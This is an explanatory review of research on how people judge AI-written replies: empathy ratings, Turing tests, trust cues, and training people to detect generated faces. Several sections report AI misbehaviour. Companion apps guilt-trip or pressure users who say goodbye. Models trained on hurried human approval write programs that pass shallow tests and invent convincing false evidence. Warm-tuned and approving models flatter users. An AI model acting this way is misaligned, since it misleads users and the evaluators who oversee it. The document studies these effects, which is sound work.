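| Howcroft and colleagues | Health workers in 13 studies | Mixed, none of them the actual patients | 0.87 |
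| Richter and colleagues | Physicians in 4 studies | Mixed, 2,604 evaluations | 1.02 |

Howcroft and colleagues calculated the figure of 1.91, while 1.3 is a rough conversion of the 0.83 points. Both are based on averages of several ratings, which makes them larger than they would be with single ratings.

There are also reasons for some caution about the pooled figures. Howcroft and colleagues attribute 97% of the variation between their studies to real differences rather than chance, so 0.87 is an average of very different results. Fourteen of the 15 studies they reviewed measured empathy with untested scales, usually a single question. The other used an established ten-item questionnaire and found an advantage of only 0.15. Human replies did better in two dermatology studies. The newer meta-analysis includes some of the same studies, so it is not independent confirmation.

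According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, a review by the psychologist Desmond Ong and others pooled 19 comparisons from a wider range of settings. All 19 favoured the generated replies, by 0.54 standard deviations on average. About half a standard deviation seems the safest estimate, because the studies with competent human writers and single ratings also show differences close to that. Nearly all of this evidence concerns GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that period, which are much older than the ones people use now.

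Patients themselves can rate chatbots less favorably. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients compared physicians' and a chatbot's replies to messages from people with cancer. On educational questions, the two had the same median empathy score, though physicians' scores tended to be slightly higher. On questions about medical decisions, the panel rated physicians' replies "mostly trustworthy" 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the chatbot's.

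### Length, attention and a reliable formula

Length is an obvious possible explanation, since a long reply looks like more effort. When Ayers and colleagues kept only the longer half of the physician replies, the preference for the chatbot fell from 78.6% to 71.4%. It fell to 62.0% when they kept only the longest quarter. But that quarter began at 62 words, so many of these replies were still far shorter than the chatbot's. The trend suggests that length, or the care that goes with it, accounts for a good part of the original result.

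Length doesn't account for all of the advantage elsewhere. Gueorguieva and colleagues' paid writers averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo, but scored 0.39 standard deviations lower. The other two models averaged 147 and 166 words and did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

Readers may also respond to signs of undivided attention. Ruben and colleagues had 11 research assistants, who did not know that any replies were generated, score each reply for 13 features. The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 on a three-point scale and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot's replies also showed much more attention to what the patient had written and more collaborative language. They told patients more often that their feelings were understandable, but this difference was smaller.

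These features are hard to separate from length, because a longer reply has room for more of them. Groups of these features accounted for 62% of the variation in empathy scores among physicians' replies but only 22% among the chatbot's, so much of why readers rated some chatbot replies as more empathetic than others is still unknown.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong emphasizes that a chatbot is always available, patient and never tired. That may matter a great deal to someone who wants to talk at two in the morning, but it can't explain much of the ratings in these experiments, because raters saw only one reply at a time. Fatigue could affect the ratings only by making a human reply shorter or more careless, and the paid writers didn't have a queue of patients to answer.

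Gueorguieva and colleagues offer the more specific explanation that models have learned a formula for sympathy that people like. They divided replies into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validation, advice and self-disclosure, and looked for common sequences. A typical generated reply restates the person's situation and validates their feelings, sometimes adds sympathy or encouragement, and then gives advice and information. This opening pattern fitted 88 to 92% of the generated replies but only 61% of the human ones.

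The tactics people used most often to express sympathy were also the ones the models used most often, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between the two rankings, but the models used them more consistently. Every GPT-4 Turbo reply paraphrased the post, and about 90% validated the writer's feelings.

None of the models' replies contained self-disclosure, such as "I've had that happen to me before too", but 17.2% of the paid writers' replies and 68.2% of ordinary Reddit users' replies did. Talking about oneself can comfort someone who feels alone, but it also moves attention away from them, so leaving it out could make a reply seem more compassionate. Models use a formula and also get high ratings, but to test whether the formula causes the ratings, researchers would need to add or remove each tactic while keeping the rest of the reply the same.

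*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* compares the models' advantage to the "wisdom of the crowd", in which the average of many guesses is more accurate than most single guesses. A model trained on many people's writing might similarly produce sympathy without any one person's lapses. This resembles the prototype account of trustworthy faces. The comparison also suggests that generated replies may do better on average because few of them are bad, not because they are better than the best human replies. The researchers here compared generated replies with ordinary human ones, except for one mild selection of five writers out of ten, so they haven't shown that generated replies are superstimuli for compassion.

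### Passing as human in conversation

The psychologists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have used versions of the Turing test to study whether models can seem human in live conversation. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge chatted by text for five minutes with either a person or a program. Judges decided that GPT-4 was human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. That gives a d′ of about 0.34 between people and GPT-4, so judges could still tell them apart slightly better than chance.

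In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they used a three-party version, in which a judge talks to a person and a model and then decides which one is the person. When a prompt told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance. This happened with both undergraduates and online participants. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), they chose the model more than 70% of the time. When a judge compares two candidates directly,

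d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

If fewer than 30% of the choices were correct, d′ was below −0.74, which indicates stronger hyperrealism than the d′ of −0.49 for White StyleGAN2 faces.

The model did not reliably pass without the persona. Its prompt was designed to make it seem human, whereas the human participants were not chosen for how human they seemed.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) report the reasons judges gave for their decisions in an earlier public test. Linguistic style made up 35% of the reasons and social or emotional traits 27%, both ahead of signs of intelligence. *Identity from the Outside* points out that such stated reasons are only suggestive, as are people's beliefs about liars. The persona's effect is better evidence that manner matters, because the underlying model was the same with and without it.

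A reply can seem compassionate without seeming especially human. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) compared advice to a friend facing a break-up, written either by people or by GPT-4, which was instructed to sound human. They kept the 50 texts from each source that earlier readers had judged most human. The people's texts still seemed more human, averaging 4.87 out of 5 against 4.40 for GPT-4's. Yet new readers rated the generated advice higher for quality and for two of three kinds of empathy. The Firefly faces and the generic voices showed a similar pattern with trust.

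### Compassion and sincerity

Readers who find generated replies more compassionate don't necessarily find them more sincere. A reply can seem compassionate because it shows understanding and concern, even if the reader doesn't believe the writer feels that concern. For example, a reader can find a hotel's letter of condolence considerate without assuming that the staff are sad.

The usual questions don't distinguish a skilfully sympathetic reply from one whose sympathy seems felt. Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked whether a reply reflected the emotional state described and whether it was compassionate or impersonal, with the last item scored in reverse. In their fourth experiment they also asked how understanding, validating and caring the replies were. A skilful reply could score well on all of these even if readers thought its writer was only doing a job. Ruben and colleagues did ask how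 much people trusted the reply, and the chatbot's replies scored 0.82 points higher on a five-point scale under either label. But trust in medical advice is a judgement about whether the advice is sound, not whether the sympathy is felt.

Festor and colleagues asked about three things separately, in experiments with 641 and 500 participants. The generated advice scored higher on whether its author seemed to detect the friend's feelings, by 0.50 and 0.68 standard deviations. It also scored higher on whether the author seemed motivated to help, by 0.34 standard deviations in the first experiment and, going by the reported averages, about 0.38 in the second. Neither experiment found a reliable difference in whether the author seemed to "experience similar emotions or situations".

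We would expect this pattern if generated text shows understanding very well but gives less impression of feeling. The question is imperfect, though, because it covers having been through something similar as well as sharing the emotion. A writer who mentions a past break-up would therefore score well on it. Self-disclosure might make human writers seem less compassionate but more emotionally involved.

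By contrast, in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing who wrote it, and generated advice had 79% higher odds of a better rating for emotional empathy. The estimate is imprecise, with plausible values from 10% to 193%.

In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) asked about sincerity more directly. They showed 168 people two pieces of dating advice, one from ChatGPT and one drawn at random from 95 human answers, and asked how "authentic" and "genuine" each was. ChatGPT's advice averaged 6.01 out of 7 and the human advice 5.62, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. *Revealing the source* also reports that raters found ChatGPT's replies to emotional problems more authentic than human replies when they didn't know the source, but less authentic when they did.

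Osborne and Bailey's result comes closest here to a blind test in which generated text seems more sincere, but it has some weaknesses. All the raters saw the same generated text. The question was about how to be authentic while dating, and ChatGPT's answer begins with the word "authenticity", so some people may have rated the topic instead of the writer. Replications with Claude and Gemini gave the same pattern, so the result is less likely to be a fluke of one text. The difference in perceived quality, at 0.54 standard deviations, was more than twice the difference in authenticity, and a general liking for the advice may have raised its authenticity score too.

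In a later experiment, Osborne and Bailey had participants compare their own written advice with ChatGPT's, which they were told came from another online worker. Participants thought ChatGPT's advice was better but their own was more authentic. This shows that people can judge quality and authenticity separately, at least when they know how one of the texts was written.

The human writers were also a poor sample of sincere people. Most were online workers, volunteers or professionals writing to a stranger, often about an imaginary situation, so their sympathy was more performed than felt. None of these studies included a letter from someone to a friend they were worried about.

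In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), 968 participants tried to support a language model that played someone with realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it, and personalized coaching made them better at expressing it. In the lens model's terms, readers rely on words of sympathy as a cue, but the cue's validity may be low even when the writer is human, because it partly reflects writing skill, where generated replies have an advantage.

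*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that we use another person's sympathy to judge how close they are to us and whether they will stand by us later. A stranger's reply may be better written and still give us less evidence of either. This might help explain why people's choices do not follow their ratings, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports.

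### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, which in some messages claims to have feelings. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examines how these companions respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a GPT model play the user in conversations on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After the companion had replied four times, the simulated user sent an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

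Some replies suggested that the user would miss out on something by leaving, and some implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye. The supportive replies in the rating studies mostly described the other person's feelings, whereas a reply that implies hurt attributes a feeling to the companion, so its sincerity depends on whether the companion has that feeling.

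These conversations show that emotional appeals occur in products people actually use. According to a survey that Festor and colleagues cite, 52% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 regularly use AI as a conversation partner. But the study simulated its users, so it can't show whether real ones would believe that the companion was hurt, and it included no goodbyes between human friends for comparison. Users of these apps also usually know they are talking to a program, which tends to weaken the advantage seen in blind ratings.

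An appeal of this kind may work even on people who don't believe it. They might stay a few more minutes out of politeness or curiosity. To distinguish them from people who do believe it, an experimenter would need to record how long people stayed and also ask whether they thought the companion minded their leaving.

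## Studies of people judging whether a language model is honest

The readers in those experiments rated how caring a reply was, but someone who asks a model about a medicine or a contract has to decide whether to believe the answer, often with little evidence except how it reads. Researchers have measured what persuades people in this position, and how a model changes when its training rewards whatever persuades them. The experiments described here all used written answers.

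### What carries over from human lie detection

Findings from human lie detection about how people judge honesty should also apply when they judge a language model, but findings about how liars behave mostly don't. Fear may give a human liar away through his voice, face or hands, but a language model has no body in which fear could show. It produces a hesitant sentence because training made those words likely at that point, not because it is under strain.

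A model's tone can still be informative if training has tied it to accuracy. People often write hesitantly when they are unsure of their facts, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. Developers can also train a model to express doubt when its answer is likely to be wrong, or to sound certain about everything. A confident tone could therefore be a good guide to accuracy in one model and useless in another, and an update could change how reliable it is.

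The amount of detail in a statement helped people detect human lies in some experiments, but people also have much less reason to rely on it when judging a language model, because a model can produce a false date or page number as easily as a true one.

Of the ways people judge each other's honesty, checking the content carries over best to language models. A reader can look up a quotation, run a program or compare a summary with the original, whether a person or a model wrote it. But this takes time and sometimes expertise, and people who lack either will judge the answer by how it sounds.

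### Errors, overconfidence and deception

A model can mislead people in at least three ways, which call for different evidence.

| Failing | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A model gives the wrong year for a battle | A reliable history book |
| Overconfidence | A model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 70 are right | Many answers that researchers can check |
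| Deception | A model gives the wrong year because the error serves some goal, although it can supply the right one | The same model's behaviour in other conditions, or its internal activity |

People can rarely tell from a single answer which of these has happened. Most participants in the studies below judged whether an answer was correct, so their mistakes show that a model misled them but don't show that they misjudged its honesty.

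*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates of their confidence. A confident answer is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where users are least able to check it.

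### Assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether an assertive style hides mistakes. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, or to use no particular tone. Online workers then marked the errors in each text. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

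The workers missed many factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material, and they missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without special instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer. In the lens model's terms, the workers treated caution as a sign of error when it was, if anything, a sign of accuracy.

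The cautious texts were more accurate partly because they tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Telling the models to be cautious also raised their refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and Hosking and colleagues left those refusals out. If the models tended to refuse the hardest requests, the remaining cautious texts would have covered easier topics. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they checked the examples, which they acknowledge is not strictly unbiased.

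An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests why style matters so much. One group of workers marked errors in 900 texts, while another scored each text for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors much less. Workers also reported more factual errors in texts that answered the wrong request, although an off-topic statement isn't necessarily false. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence their other answers.

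Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Sounding assertive may make a text seem better, or good texts may sound more assured. If assertiveness does raise quality scores, training on those scores would push models towards it. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large number of human preferences, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and a single model could differ from the others for many reasons.

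### Expressed confidence and length

A language model's internal probabilities often indicate its accuracy better than its answers do. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can measure how strongly it favours one answer over the others. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, compared these probabilities with the judgements of 301 people who saw only the model's explanations. Each person estimated how likely the model's answer was to be right for 40 questions.

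The researchers measured two things. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. To calculate the error, they grouped answers by confidence and took

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, and 45 of them (75%) are right. They are 60% confident in each of another 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. Their calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. Discrimination is the chance that they have more confidence in a random right answer than in a random wrong one, so 50% means no ability to tell them apart. Someone who says "50%" every time would be perfectly calibrated if half the answers were right, but would have no discrimination.

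Discrimination was 75 to 78% for the models' hidden probabilities and 59 to 60% for people reading the ordinary explanations. With the paired-comparison formula used earlier for the Turing test, this gives a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for people. People were therefore only slightly better at this than at detecting human lies, although the model that wrote the explanation had a much better signal.

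Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, at least on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. As a result, the two models that answered multiple-choice questions were right only 50 to 55% of the time, and a participant who expected a model's usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

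In a second set of experiments, each answer began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Confident wording and longer explanations both raised people's confidence considerably, but longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance. People thus relied on length even though it wasn't a valid cue, much as they relied on a pleasant face in the lie-detection studies.

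The wording in this experiment was also uninformative, because the researchers assigned it regardless of how confident the model was. To test the effect of informative wording, they analysed only the trials in which it happened to match the model's hidden probability. In those trials, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. So people can use an admission of doubt sensibly when training or design makes it a reliable sign of the model's uncertainty. The participants still didn't choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions, since people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one.

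### Explanations for false claims

Unlike those experiments, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied deliberately false explanations. The researchers gave GPT-3 a headline or trivia statement and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...", whatever the facts, so the deception was theirs rather than the model's. The 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the system's verdict, either alone or with an explanation, and could then change their ratings. About half of the verdicts were false.

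Labelling false headlines as true raised belief in them by 0.71 points, and adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. Labelling true headlines as false lowered belief in them more when the label came with a false explanation. So the explanations had an effect beyond the authority of the system giving the labels.

The title's comparison with honest AI has weaker support. People changed their ratings more after false explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but Danry and colleagues had not planned this analysis. The difference may also have arisen because false explanations had more room to change ratings, if people's first guesses were better than chance. Someone who rates a true headline 3.5 can move up by only 1.5 points when the system correctly labels it true, but down by 2.5 when the system labels it false. The researchers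 found no difference between honest and false explanations in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so it's not clear what would have made the false ones inherently more convincing.

Explanations increased belief in false headlines less when they were logically invalid, meaning that the explanation could be true without making the headline true. Logical invalidity made no reliable difference for true headlines. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably better protected. Those who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines that came with a false explanation, though they may have overrated their knowledge.

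More recent work studies conversations rather than one-line explanations. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) cites evidence that models persuade people mainly by supplying a lot of relevant evidence. If claims that only appear factual work in the same way, a model could persuade people of falsehoods without being unusually warm or candid.

### Training on hurried judgements

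In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training rewards whatever looks right to people. They used two tasks where they could establish the correct answer.

In the first, a model read a passage and a question with two possible answers, then chose an answer and argued for it. Several people with no time limit had determined the right answer in advance. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, which numbered 34 on average. The models were versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then.

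Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a score that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments. The other used a score based on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a score, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the habits of their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The correlation between this score and an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts.

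The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten computing or engineering students who knew Python. All had passed a trial stage that removed careless people, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after training. They had three minutes for each question, so nobody could read a whole passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and would take about 15 minutes to read. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

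| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

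These figures also show where the extra approval went. An evaluator makes an error by approving a wrong output or rejecting a right one. Let r be the change in the share of outputs that are right and approved, and w the change in the share that are wrong and approved. If correctness stays the same,

change in approval = r + w

change in error rate = w − r

Approval of programs rose by 14.3 points, and practically all of that rise went to programs that didn't work. For questions scored by general preferences, wrong answers received 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points. For questions scored by judgements of arguments, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approval of right ones fell by 4.8.

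Evaluators used the full three minutes for questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the increase in errors. The increase also wasn't caused by a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained.

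The trained models misled people mostly through the content of their answers. Both trained and untrained models invented evidence, but the trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that appeared to settle the question. They also contradicted themselves less. An untrained model might argue for one answer and end up defending the other, which exposed the error. In one programming case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but evaluators rejected it more easily because it was clearly laid out and its mistake was visible. The trained model's incorrect programs were generally more tangled, so people had to rely on their own simple tests.

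The programs convinced people by passing an evaluator's tests rather than by seeming sincere. Checking content therefore offers no protection if the check is as shallow as the one used in training.

### The dispute over Wen's training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training produced much of this effect. They found that the question-answering model was trained on only the first part of each passage, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. The scores used to train the model didn't depend on the passage. When they repeated the training, they got a model that chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

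A model in that position can learn to argue well without learning to be right, much like the judge who adds up cues that don't include truth. Chandna and colleagues then used the full passage for both the model's input and the scoring, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Their result is good evidence that preference training can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show what went wrong before. When they restored the cuts and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the score rose. That earlier pattern had suggested the model was exploiting the score, and the newer model or the added reasoning may have removed it. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would have accepted fewer wrong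 answers from the corrected model.

Wen's side replies in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many developers with limited computing power cut long texts in the same way. They also defend computing one of the scores without the passage, because real raters often have no time to check a long source. This is true of some rating work, but the original paper did not present the missing passage as part of its design. The critics also found shortened problems in the programming task, but said they would be surprised if this accounted for most of the effect there, so the programming result is the stronger one.

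The dispute also helps to interpret the most striking figure in the table, the error rate of 58.5%. According to the critics, the question-answering model was right about half the time both before and after training on general preferences. If the same was true after training on judgements of arguments, an error rate of 58.5% would be worse than guessing. It would mean that people approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones, a d′ of roughly −0.4. This is close to the result for White StyleGAN2 faces, although people were judging truth here and humanness there. However, it occurred in only one of the three settings, and neither of the question-answering scores took account of the passage. The right answers also came from the same small model, so they may have been poorly argued. A fairer test of a superstimulus would compare the model's wrong answers with right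 answers from people who argue well.

### Models trained to be warm

Wen and colleagues trained models on scores meant to stand in for human approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, instead trained five models to sound warmer. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone while keeping the meaning the same, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, involves no human preferences.

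The warm versions were wrong more often on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't describe this average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

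The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the training procedure itself probably did not cause the gap between the warm models and the originals. The warm models did about as well as before on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and their shorter answers explained little of the gap. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

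This study examined models' answers and didn't test whether people believed them, but it shows how training can change the validity of a trust cue. Suppose a reader sees equal numbers of answers from an original model that is wrong 20% of the time and a warm version that is wrong 27.4% of the time. Warmth then has a correlation of about −0.09 with being right. The correlation is as weak as that of the average cue to human lying, and it is negative even though people tend to take warmth as a sign of good intentions.

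Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible explanations. In human conversation, warmth often goes with white lies and softened truths, so a model that learns one may learn the other. Alternatively, human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in the models' earlier training, and the new training strengthened that tendency. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart from their results, and they don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect.

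### Trust in models that flatter

A flattering answer may contain no factual error, which makes it harder to catch. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users too readily or approves of whatever they have done. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided against the writer of every post, but the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

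They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in such a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with a model for eight turns about a real quarrel of their own. Those who used the approving model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

Participants also trusted the approving model more. The researchers measured belief in the adviser's ability separately from belief in its integrity, which is the closest measure of honesty in any of these studies. Integrity ratings were 6 to 9% higher for the approving model, both in the imagined quarrels that varied the reply's style and in the live conversations. Participants often described such models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although the models had mostly repeated the participants' own views.

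The size of the flattery effect is uncertain because the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. The model that didn't flatter always disapproved, so part of the difference may come from people distrusting a critic. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

A friendly, human-like tone made little difference to most of the results. The exception was trust in the adviser's integrity, which approval raised less when the reply was warm than when it was plain. The published coefficients suggest that the gain almost disappeared with a warm reply, though the estimate is imprecise. Perhaps praise seems more sincere when the adviser isn't obviously eager to please. In another experiment, participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought a model had, but approval influenced both groups' views of the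 quarrel about equally. As with the companion apps' goodbyes, a message can influence people who say they don't trust it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the withdrawal as a sign that changes to a model's personality can affect deployed systems as they did in the team's experiments. The episode was not a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much the feedback contributed to the flattery. The flattery was also obvious enough to cause concern, and a milder version might have lasted longer.

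Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed models to mislead people, but are less sure how far training on paid raters' judgements does so. The effects may differ because a user rating a reply about their own quarrel wants to be in the right, while a paid rater reading about a stranger's quarrel has less at stake.

### Careful judges and better scores

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, rewarding the question-answering model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the other scores. For questions, approval hardly increased, because nothing in the training improved the arguments and many evaluators said they weren't sure. For programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence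 was better justified. The choice of score therefore matters a good deal, although developers can rarely check every answer this way.

More careful judges probably help too. Hosking and colleagues found errors that the online workers had missed, and Wen's team took its correct answers from people who had no time limit. But neither study randomly gave some evaluators more time or recruited separate groups of experts and novices, so we can't tell how much of the evaluators' difficulty came from the time limit and how much from the quality of the false arguments. Skill should matter most where the answer depends on specialist knowledge. The participants in Steyvers's study, who mostly lacked it, were right only 33% of the time when they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, while the model's own answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

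None of these experiments shows a model deliberately deceiving its judges. Wen's models became more misleading because training favoured outputs that scored well, which doesn't require intent. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs in response to a hidden trigger, but it did little better than chance on Wen's models. That could mean that nothing like deception was happening inside them, or that the detector measures the wrong thing.

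None of the studies described here shows a model displaying emotion to seem honest. Emotion played almost no part in the misleading answers that Wen's evaluators accepted. Researchers deliberately made Ibrahim's models warmer, but nobody tested whether the warmth made people more likely to accept the models' false answers.

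## Trials of ways to make judges harder to mislead

When people judge a model's answers by how confident, long or friendly they are, researchers could train them, tell them where an item came from, hide the features that sway them, or give them evidence that doesn't depend on how an answer is presented. The trials of training and source labels mostly used still pictures, so they are better evidence about spotting generated faces than about judging whether a model is honest.

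### Five-minute and thirty-minute lessons

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a lesson of about five minutes. Participants saw six generated faces with their flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then did ten practice trials, with feedback after each answer, and looked at the flawed faces again. In the test, which used faces from StyleGAN3, some participants judged one face at a time, while others picked the generated face from a pair. The table shows the average d′ for trained and untrained groups, which consisted of different people.

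| Viewers and task | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Typical viewers, one face | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognizers, one face | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Typical viewers, pairs | −0.32 | −0.09 |
| Super-recognizers, pairs | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The lesson raised typical viewers' accuracy from below chance to chance, so it removed their hyperrealism but did not enable them to recognize generated faces. Super-recognizers gained a moderate ability to do so.

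When shown one face at a time, typical viewers identified 51% of the generated faces after training, compared with 31% without it. But they also became more likely to call any face generated. Estimated from the average scores, their rate of wrongly rejecting real faces was roughly 46% without training and 51% with it. For super-recognizers, it was about 37% either way.

Trained viewers also took nearly twice as long over each face. Looking longer doesn't seem to be enough, because a second untrained group took 2.3 seconds per face and did no better than the group that took 1.6. It is less clear whether learning about the flaws or getting feedback improved their accuracy, since feedback alone could teach people whose instincts are usually wrong to distrust them.

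Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, gave some of their 184 participants a longer lesson halfway through a test, while the others had a coffee break. The lesson improved accuracy moderately, mainly on generated faces, but trained participants also misjudged more real ones. One reason may be that the lesson presented lopsided or badly proportioned features as possible signs of a generated face. Miller's raters found StyleGAN2 faces more symmetrical and better proportioned than real ones. Some of Rehman's generated faces came from a tool built on StyleGAN2, so the advice could have misled participants about those faces.

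The best result for recognising real pictures comes from Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. They gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute talk on the flaws of diffusion images, and tested them on 40 pictures before and 40 after. The pictures included groups and candid scenes as well as portraits, and the analysts could look for as long as they liked. Overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Accuracy on real pictures rose by 14.2 points, which implies a rise of only about 4 points on generated ones.

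The talk included seven real pictures and warned against relying too much on any single sign, which may have kept the analysts from becoming too suspicious. But the gain on real pictures could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 27.7 points. Practice could also account for some of the improvement, because every analyst had practised on 40 pictures before the second test and no group practised without hearing the talk.

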